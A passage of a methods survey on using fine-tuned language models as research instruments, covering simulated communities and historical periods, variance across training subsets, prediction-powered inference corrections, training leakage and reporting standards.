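Researchers also have to decide who belongs to the group. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, divided the users of 112 Reddit forums into communities in five ways, including by forum, by the content of their posts and by who replied to whom. They trained one LoRA adapter for each way of dividing them, with the community's name in the prompt. When they grouped users by forum, a classifier identified the community behind a generated text with an F1 score of 0.26, where chance would give about 0.10. When they grouped users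 by content, it scored only 0.13, but the texts as a whole were more like real Reddit comments. The communities differ between groupings, so some sets may be harder to tell apart than others. Still, two researchers with the same comments could get quite different models of "the community" because they grouped users differently.

Comparing a model's answers with a survey can show whether the writers are representative enough for a given question, and *CommunityLM* and the news-diet study both did this. But using a model in place of a group is most attractive where surveys are difficult. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* describes tuning models on text from online communities about dieting and body image, then giving them an eating-disorder questionnaire. And a new survey is impossible for people who lived a century ago.

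### What the base model has already learned

GPT-3 got 28 of the 30 partisan items right without fine-tuning on the tweets, so it had already learned a lot about both parties. A fine-tuned model's answer therefore reflects both the group's texts and what the base model had already learned. Subtracting one group's result from the other's removes the base model's influence if that influence shifts both results equally, but the positive bias in the Yelp experiment shows that it can affect some answers more than others.

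A fine-tuned model should also do better than a current model given only the group's name. *Handle with CARE* (2026) compared real and simulated reactions in 207 Reddit forums and found that describing the community in the prompt made the simulated averages much more realistic, especially with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The problem is clearest with historical texts, because a modern base model has learned things that nobody in the period could have known. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages from books of 1905 to 1914, for $29.50. They showed experts four answers to each question, one of them a genuine passage, and asked them to pick it out. The experts chose the genuine passage 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent of the time. If the two had been equally convincing,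 each would have been chosen about 43 percent of the time.

The researchers trained five versions of the model, each leaving out a different fifth of the passages. They put each question only to the version that had not been trained on its passage, so the experiment does not show how much the versions' answers to the same question would have differed.

Researchers can keep modern knowledge out of a model by training it from scratch on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, whose developers took even the instruction-tuning examples from historical documents. As expected, TypewriterLM assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, while a modern Llama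 model shows no such drop. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the same approach to Classical Chinese.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, compared such models with modern ones on 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. Some questions ask for a missing phrase or sentence, some for a fact or inference, and some for a short passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced. The first three columns of scores run from 0 to 100, and on the passages a genuine answer averages 90:

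| Model | Missing text | Knowledge | New passages | Error in apparent date (years) | Authentic style (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 22.6 | 32.9 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 62.7 | 53.8 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 96.1 | 71.4 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's style far more authentic but made it much worse at supplying missing text. A researcher who judged the model only by its style would have missed this decline. Despite its modern training, GPT-6 Astra wrote better passages than Talkie, though Underwood and colleagues found that such models exaggerate the past, for example by making female characters too pious.

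Researchers measured how much probability the open models gave to genuine answers compared with false or anachronistic ones, and Talkie scored highest. A study of changing manners might use these probabilities to compare how likely a piece of advice was in 1850 and in 1910. But the differences between models were small, and the researchers judge that none is yet good enough for such a study. They also point out that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites.

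Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used Talkie to influence living people instead. Their 240 participants talked with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral judgements. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today value being kind and honest, and how much people did 100 years ago. At first, both groups thought morality had declined. Talking with Talkie removed this impression, shifting the difference between the two ratings by 0.87 points, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5.5. Yakura and colleagues say the experiment does not establish what people in 1930 believed. The two models differ in style and ability as well as in the age of their training data.

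### The wording of the question

Changing a few words after the name moved the accuracy of *CommunityLM* from 84.7 to 97.3 percent. The news-diet models were less sensitive to wording. Their correlation was 0.458 with the original questions, 0.500 when synonyms replaced some of the words, and 0.406 when the questions were translated into another language and back. Researchers can reduce the effect of wording by choosing several wordings before seeing any results and averaging over them. In the test with ten models, every model should get all the wordings.

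### Differences of opinion within a group

Even a model that gets a group's average right may make its members too similar. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models answer World Values Survey questions as particular respondents in 12 countries, using a description of about 60 words for each respondent. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the real answers, so the ideal ratio is 1.

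The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, and instruction tuning cut this to 0.59. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had also fine-tuned on survey answers, scored 0.50 overall and 0.11 for Nigeria. A model that always gives the most likely answer should lose some variety, because people who fit the same description still disagree. Sampling should restore that variety if the model's probabilities are realistic, but raising the temperature from 0 to 1 only moved the score from 0.50 to 0.51.

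Fine-tuning on survey answers improves predictions in other ways. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,362 survey questions and reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46 percent compared with other methods. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) also reports better predictions, but the predicted answers were still less diverse than the human ones.

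Models can also overstate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models given only a demographic description exaggerated them two- to fourfold. The test with ten models would not detect this, because it measures how much models trained on different texts disagree with each other, not how much the people do. An exaggerated gap would only make the test's p-value smaller.

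### SurveyBot3000

Few fine-tuned instruments have faced as demanding a test as SurveyBot3000, which predicts how answers to different survey items are related. From the wording alone, it might estimate how strongly agreement with "I worry a lot" correlates with agreement with "I sleep badly". *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* compares its predictions with human answers, first in a pilot study and then in a preregistered study with new items:

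| Predicted quantity | Accuracy in pilot | Accuracy with new items |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two items | .71 | .59 |
| Reliability of a scale | .89 | .84 |
| Correlation between two scales | .89 | .84 |

Scales combine several items, so errors on single items partly cancel out. The average error for a pair of items was .17, so a predicted correlation of .30 could easily be .13 or .47. That may be accurate enough to find overlapping questionnaires among thousands, but not to replace data on a particular pair. The drop from .71 to .59 also suggests that studies that test a model only once may overstate its accuracy.

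### Generated stories in place of children's books

Psychologists who study reading need to know how often children meet each word, but collections of children's books are scarce. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Useful Linguistic Corpora?*, Schepens, Woloszyn and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning it, to write 20 German stories based on each of 500 children's book titles. They generated 6.3 million words for about $16 and compared them with childLex, a corpus of the books themselves.

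Word frequencies in the stories and the books correlated at 0.88, or 0.69 on a logarithmic scale, which gives rare words more weight. The stories contained 46,409 different words, compared with 182,454 in the books. Common words such as "guckte" ("looked") never appeared in the stories. "Namens" ("by the name of") was about 45 times as frequent there as in the books, perhaps because English stories often begin with "There was an X called Y".

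Even so, word frequencies from the generated stories predicted how quickly children in the first four grades recognised words slightly better than frequencies from the books did. This does not show that the stories resemble what children read, because among the ten corpora that Schepens and colleagues compared, those with smaller vocabularies generally predicted reading times better. Using the stories also made the effect of word frequency look smaller. For second-graders, the estimated effect was about a third smaller with the stories (−0.017) than with the books (−0.025).

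A year later they repeated the procedure with a newer version of GPT-3.5, and the logarithmic word frequencies correlated at 0.87 with those from the first attempt. The two generated corpora were more like each other than the first one was like the books. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the number of different words in the children's stories from about 85,000 to 111,000, in corpora of about 23 million words each, but the stories still had a much poorer vocabulary than the books.

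## How can a study estimate, reduce and report the sensitivity?

Researchers can estimate how much a finding depends on the training subset by fine-tuning several models on different subsets and computing the finding with each. Averaging over the models reduces the errors that differ between them, but not an error they all share. To correct a shared error, researchers need some texts with trusted human labels.

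### Repeating the fine-tuning

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the quantity the study will report, such as the share of abstracts that use machine learning, or the gap in that share between two fields.
2. Before seeing any results, list the choices that would have been equally acceptable, such as other subsets and seeds, and perhaps other base models, prompts and generation settings.
3. Set aside the test texts, so that no model trains on them.
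4. Draw several subsets and fine-tune one model on each, with a new seed every time and the same recipe.
5. Compute the quantity with every model, and report all the results with their mean and standard deviation.

In the earlier example, the estimated share had a standard deviation of 0.06 between subsets and 0.03 between runs on one subset, and a single yes-or-no label had one of 0.5. The variance formula gives these standard errors:

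| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One model, 10,000 texts | 0.067 |
| One model, 100,000 texts | 0.067 |
| One subset, ten seeds, 1,000 texts per model | 0.061 |
| Five subsets, two seeds each, 1,000 texts per model | 0.029 |
| Ten subsets, one seed each, 1,000 texts per model | 0.022 |

Collecting ten times as many texts from one model barely reduces the standard error, and training with ten seeds on one subset reduces it only a little. Training ten models, each on a different subset, cuts it by two thirds with the same total number of texts. If labelling takes few resources, all ten models can label the same 10,000 texts, which gives about the same precision and lets the researcher compare the models text by text.

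An estimate of 45 percent from ten such models would have a 95 percent interval of about 40 to 50 percent, compared with 32 to 58 percent for one model. The standard deviation is harder to estimate. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could be 0.7 to 1.8 times the one measured with ten models, and 0.5 to 6 times the one measured with three.

For a fixed number of runs, using a new subset every time gives the most precise average. But only repeated runs on the same subset can separate the effect of the examples from training randomness. With $R$ runs per subset,

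$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subset}}=s^2_{\text{means}}-\frac{s^2_{\text{within}}}{R}$$

where $s_{\text{means}}$ is the standard deviation of the subsets' average results and $s_{\text{within}}$ is the typical standard deviation between runs on one subset. If these are 0.064 and 0.03 with two runs each, the estimate for the subsets is 0.060. With few subsets the formula can give a negative number, which means that the study found no effect of the subset beyond training randomness.

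*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends varying as many sources of chance as possible. On five tasks, the researchers retrained models 200 times for each source. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. However, each resampling also changed the test examples, and on the classification tasks the variation was about what small test sets alone would produce. The result therefore does not show that the choice of *training* examples mattered most.

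Their advice on averaging is more useful here. Averaging any number of runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two runs in which everything varied. Varying everything except the training settings, such as the learning rate, gave much more precise averages. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they also searched for the best settings for every run.

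### Bootstrap samples, disjoint parts and random halves

The ten subsets in the example contain 500 labelled abstracts each, so the researcher would have to label all 5,000. A researcher with only 500 labels has to make several training sets out of those. The methods differ in how much the sets overlap. The last column shows how much a simple average, here the share of "yes" labels, would vary between sets if the true share is one half:

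| Training sets | Different abstracts in each | Shared by two sets | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New samples of 500 | 500 | almost none | 2.2 points |
| New samples of 250 | 250 | almost none | 3.2 points |
| Bootstrap samples of one set of 500 | about 316 | about 200 | 2.2 points |
| Random halves of one set of 500 | 250 | about 125 | 2.2 points |
| Five disjoint parts of one set of 500 | 100 | 0 | 5.0 points |

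Random halves vary less than new samples of 250 because they have many abstracts in common. For a simple average, the overlap and the smaller size cancel out, so the spread between halves equals the spread between new samples of 500. This need not hold for a language model, because a model trained on 250 abstracts may make different kinds of mistakes from one trained on 500, and overlap between training sets does not reduce the randomness of training. In the experiment by Wiegand and colleagues, the spread in the loss fell much more slowly as the training set grew than it would for an average. Researchers should therefore report the size at which they measured the spread and treat any conversion to another size as a guess.

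Bootstrap samples are as large as the original dataset, but their repeated examples can make the models worse, as they did in LABOR-LLM. Splitting the dataset into disjoint parts gives the cleanest comparison, since the models share no examples, but each model learns from much less data.

Overlap matters even more when a researcher averages the results. For $k$ results with variance $V$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, Bouthillier and colleagues' formula gives

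$$\text{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

Only the first term disappears as $k$ grows. Simple averages computed on two random halves of the same set have a correlation of about 0.5, so the average over 100 halves has a standard error of 2.2 points, the same as for the original 500 labels. Dividing the observed spread of 2.2 points by the square root of 100 would give 0.22, which is ten times too small. Resampling the 500 labels can show how uncertain a result is, but it adds no information about the other abstracts.

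A resampled design also needs separate test texts, because almost none of the 500 labelled abstracts would be missing from all ten bootstrap samples.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

Averaging can make the instrument itself more reliable. Eaton and colleagues study stacking, in which a regression combines the predictions of $k$ independently trained models. If two researchers each build such a combination, the expected squared difference between their predictions is at most

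$$4\,(\bar R_k-\bar R_{2k})$$

where $\bar R_k$ is the expected squared error with $k$ models and $\bar R_{2k}$ the error with twice as many. Suppose the error on held-out texts is 0.150 with five models and 0.149 with ten. Two independent combinations of five would then differ by a squared distance of at most 0.004, or typically about 0.06 in the predicted probability. Eaton and colleagues suggest doubling the number of models until the error hardly falls any further.

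The bound limits disagreement but does not measure accuracy. If every model is wrong in the same way, combining them changes little and the bound is small. Suppose the annotator misread one kind of abstract, so all the models overestimate the share by 4 points. The typical total error is $\sqrt{4^2+2.2^2}$, or 4.6 points, with ten subsets and falls only to 4 points with a thousand.

### Correcting the result with a validation sample

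Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct a model's errors that works for any model, however inaccurate. The researcher applies the model to $N$ unlabelled texts and also to a validation sample of $n$ texts that people have labelled. The validation sample shows how far the model is off on average, and the researcher adds that difference to the model's result:

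$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\hat y_j\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's label and $y$ the human one, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

Suppose a model labels 46 percent of 10,000 abstracts "yes". The researcher reads another 400, chosen at random, and finds 160 true cases. On these 400, the model wrongly answers "yes" 44 times and misses 16 cases. It therefore overstates the share of true cases by (44 − 16)/400, or 7 percentage points. Subtracting this from 46 percent gives a corrected estimate of 39 percent.

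| Estimate | Share | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 46% | 0.5 points | 45.0–47.0% |
| 400 human labels only | 40% | 2.4 points | 35.2–44.8% |
| Corrected | 39% | 2.0 points | 35.1–42.9% |
| Corrected, with a weight of 0.66 | 39.3% | 1.8 points | 35.9–42.8% |

The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 620 human labels. If the model had made only 20 errors, 10 of each kind, the estimate would have been as precise as one from about 1,600 human labels.

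*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the model's predictions are poor, the basic correction can make the result less precise than using the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. If the model is useless, the weight is near 0 and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone, but it can be when there are very few labels.

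The correction also stops a bad training subset from systematically moving the interval's centre away from the share that human readers would find, though such a subset still makes the interval wider. Suppose a model trained on another subset labels only 36 percent of the 10,000 abstracts "yes". On the 400 validation abstracts, it wrongly answers "yes" 12 times and misses 32 cases, so it understates the share by 5 points. The two models' uncorrected estimates are 10 points apart, but the corrected ones are 39 percent for the first model and 41 percent for the second.

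### Correcting a gap or a regression

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan's econometric framework, *Large Language Models* (revised December 2025), applies the same idea to regressions. The researcher regresses the model's labels on a variable such as the field, then regresses the model's errors in the validation sample on the same variable, and subtracts the second slope from the first.

In the earlier example of a false gap, the share of machine learning according to the model's labels was 7 points higher in environmental science than in economics, although the true shares were equal. Using the validation sample to correct for the model's errors would, on average, reduce the gap to zero. With 2,000 abstracts per field and another 250 per field for validation, the corrected gap would have a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.1 for a gap estimated from the human labels alone.

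That is too imprecise to detect a small gap. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,600 human labels per field, even with unlimited labels from the model, compared with 4,200 without the model. A precise comparison between groups can therefore require thousands of human labels even with the correction.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, for which trained people had already recorded the policy topic. They simulated 1,000 studies per setting, each using 5,000 bills and the human labels for only 250 of them. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, and their confidence intervals missed the true value far too often. The corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. In every setting, they also had smaller average squared errors than estimates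 from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 labels.

These simulations used general models and varied the model and the prompt. The argument applies equally to models fine-tuned on different subsets, as long as the validation labels are not used in training. It also applies to models that answer in place of people. Ludwig and colleagues recommend collecting answers from at least some real respondents and using the simulated answers to make estimates from that sample more precise.

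### Why the training labels cannot double as validation labels

A fine-tuned model may label its own training examples almost perfectly. If the researcher uses the same examples for validation, the model will seem to make almost no errors and the correction will be close to zero.

Song and colleagues used data on house prices to measure the damage from training a model on the same labelled examples that are used to correct its estimates. Their model was based on decision trees. They used 1,000 labelled houses for the correction and had another 1,000 for training. When they trained only on the second group, the 90 percent interval for the effect of income contained the true value 89 percent of the time. When they trained on both groups, the interval contained the true value only 51 percent of the time, and it was less than a third as wide as an interval from human-collected data alone. With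 23,000 other houses in the training data, reusing the 1,000 correction houses did no visible harm.

The simplest remedy is to keep some labels out of training, but then the model learns from fewer examples. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every label for both purposes by means of cross-fitting. With 500 labelled abstracts, it works like this:

1. Divide the abstracts at random into ten folds of 50.
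2. Fine-tune ten models, each on the 450 abstracts outside one fold.
3. Measure each model's errors on the 50 abstracts it has not seen, and average all 500 errors.
4. Apply all ten models to the unlabelled abstracts, average their results, and subtract the average error.

Cross-fitting corrects each model's predictions using only labels that the model was not trained on. In an example on deforestation in the Amazon, with 319 labelled plots of land, it gave narrower intervals than either the labels alone or a single split into training and validation data. The intervals also changed less from one random split to another. However, Song and colleagues found that cross-fitted intervals were sometimes wider than those from labels alone when the model's predictions were weak.

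The spread between the ten fine-tuned models from cross-fitting is a poor measure of sensitivity to the training subset. Any two of these models share 400 of their 450 training abstracts, so they will usually agree much more than models trained on separate samples.

Choosing a prompt or learning rate can cause a milder form of the same problem. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the validation sample both to pick the model and prompt with the smallest bias and to correct the result. Song and colleagues advise against correcting with data that was used in selecting the model. With two or three options the harm is probably small, but a researcher who tries a hundred should use separate labels for the choice and the correction.

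### Choosing which texts people label

Reading a random sample is wasteful when the category is rare. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) presents design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers label some kinds of text more often than others, provided they know each text's probability of selection. For every text, the method computes a value that takes the place of the label in the analysis:

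$$\tilde y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{r_i}{\pi_i}\left(y_i-\hat g_i\right)$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the human label based on the model's label and other information, $r_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting the text for human labelling. If $\hat g_i$ is 0.8 and nobody reads the text, the value is 0.8. If the text had a 5 percent chance of selection and a person labels it "no" (0), the value is 0.8 − 20 × 0.8, or −15.2. This value isn't meaningful for a single text, but the text also represents about 19 similar texts that nobody read, and the errors balance out on average.

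The method fails if the probabilities are unknown, and a researcher who reads whatever looks interesting cannot work them out later. In another experiment by Song and colleagues, expensive houses were two to ten times as likely as others to have a recorded price. Every method gave biased results, including the analysis that ignored the model and used only the recorded prices.

All these corrections also treat the human labels as correct. If the annotator who misread one kind of abstract also labels the validation sample, the corrected result will contain the same mistake. Two annotators working independently can at least show which labels are doubtful. Even low error rates can bias results from labelled images too, as Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues found in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*.

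### Training leakage

The texts used to test how well a model predicts something should not have influenced its training in a way that inflates the result. Ludwig and colleagues call this condition "no training leakage". They gave GPT-4o the first half of each bill description from 1973 to 2016, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore everything after the bill's date, it still completed 330. With news headlines about companies, a similar instruction raised the number from 60 to 73.

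They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted, for 91.2 percent of bills, whether the bill would pass the House of Representatives, and they attribute this to leakage. But only 7.4 percent of the bills passed, so always answering "no" would have been right for 92.6 percent of them. The completed descriptions are much better evidence that the model had seen the bills.

Ludwig and colleagues describe several ways to avoid the problem:

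- Use a model whose weights were public before anyone wrote the test texts.
- Use confidential documents that never entered a public collection.
- Draw the test texts at random from a complete, known collection. The model may have seen some of them, but no more often than the rest of the collection, so the result holds for that collection.

Fine-tuning adds a second way for test data to leak into training. The same abstract may appear in the training subset as a preprint and in the test set as a journal article. Researchers should remove such near-duplicates before drawing any subsets. Otherwise, a subset may seem better only because it contains more of the test set.

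### What a closed model hides

Many researchers fine-tune or prompt closed models, which they can reach only through a company's service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three things that researchers cannot know when they use such models.

The model may no longer be the same, because companies update models without always announcing it and eventually withdraw them. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.

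It can also be unclear what produced an answer, because a service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or other tools to the language model. Finally, providers of closed models usually withhold the full token probabilities and always withhold the model's internal activity. Researchers therefore can't use many measures of confidence, and they can't measure local stability, which requires small changes to the embeddings.

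Downloadable weights solve most of these problems, since a researcher can keep a copy, run it without additions and read every probability. The weights do not reveal the pretraining data, though, and results can still vary with hardware and software. Michaelov and colleagues advise using an open-weight model whenever possible and recording the source and date of the download.

They make exceptions for some uses. Researchers can use a closed model to prove that a behaviour is possible, or to generate a solution that someone can check independently. They are mainly concerned with claims about the models themselves. If a study only uses a model to label texts, a validation sample makes the estimate valid even if nobody knows how the model works. The study should publish the labels, because other researchers may be unable to reproduce them later.

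Closed services also limit experiments that vary the training subset. A researcher can upload different subsets but may not be able to set the seed, as Athey and colleagues found. The fine-tuned models may become unavailable when the company withdraws the base model.

### What to report

Existing guidelines cover much of what readers need. *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) requires authors to share their code, prompts, model settings, fine-tuning data and human validation data. They must also explain how they dealt with randomness, for example by reporting the mean and standard deviation of several runs. If a model changes over time, authors should give its exact name and the date they used it.

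Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, set a minimum of five items: the model, the date, the means of access, all settings and the full prompts. They also ask researchers to publish failed attempts and to state what they want to draw conclusions about. Their five items do not include the fine-tuning data or the spread between training sets. For a study that uses a fine-tuned model as an instrument, a minimal report would contain:

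1. **The claim.** The quantity, and whether the claim concerns one model, all models trained in this way, or the texts or people themselves.
2. **The training data.** The pool, the size of the subset, how the researcher drew it, and the labelling guidelines.
3. **The model.** The exact base model and date, the fine-tuning method, its settings and the seeds.
4. **The outputs.** The prompts, generation settings, software, hardware and batch size, and the outputs themselves.
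5. **The spread.** The number of subsets and runs, how much the subsets overlap, and the result from each model.
6. **The validation.** How the researcher chose the validation texts, whether they stayed out of training, and the result with the model alone, with human labels alone, and with the correction.
7. **The failures.** Missing answers, failed runs, and every other combination of model, prompt and subset that the researcher tried.

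When a finding is a comparison, the study should also report the share of models in which the difference has the same direction. Bouthillier and colleagues propose a similar rule for comparing two training methods. One method should win in at least about 75 percent of paired runs, with strong enough evidence to rule out a tie. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75 percent of the meaningful differences, while this rule with 50 runs missed about 30 percent.

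### When only one run is affordable

If the study measures something about texts, a researcher who can train only one model should put the remaining effort into a random validation sample. In the examples above, averaging over ten models trained on different subsets gave a standard error of 2.2 points and required 5,000 human labels. One model with 500 training labels and 400 validation labels gave a standard error of 2.0 points or less. The validation sample also corrected errors that all ten models might have shared.

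A study that makes a claim about the training data itself, such as that insecure code makes a model misaligned, needs to repeat the training, even if it has a validation sample. A single run shows only that the effect can happen, and the study should report this limit.

A second run is very useful if the researcher has the resources for it, and it should use both a new subset and a new seed. If the two models estimate the share at 41 and 49 percent, the estimated standard deviation is $8/\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.7 points. That figure is extremely uncertain, because two models can happen to agree even when the spread across runs is large. But if the second model reverses the finding, the researcher knows not to publish the first result as it stands.

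Repeating the experiment with a smaller base model or with LoRA can give a rough estimate of the spread, although the results of Diddee and Ippolito suggest that an estimate from LoRA may not hold for full fine-tuning. The researcher can also publish the whole labelled pool with the recipe, so that others can train on a different subset.
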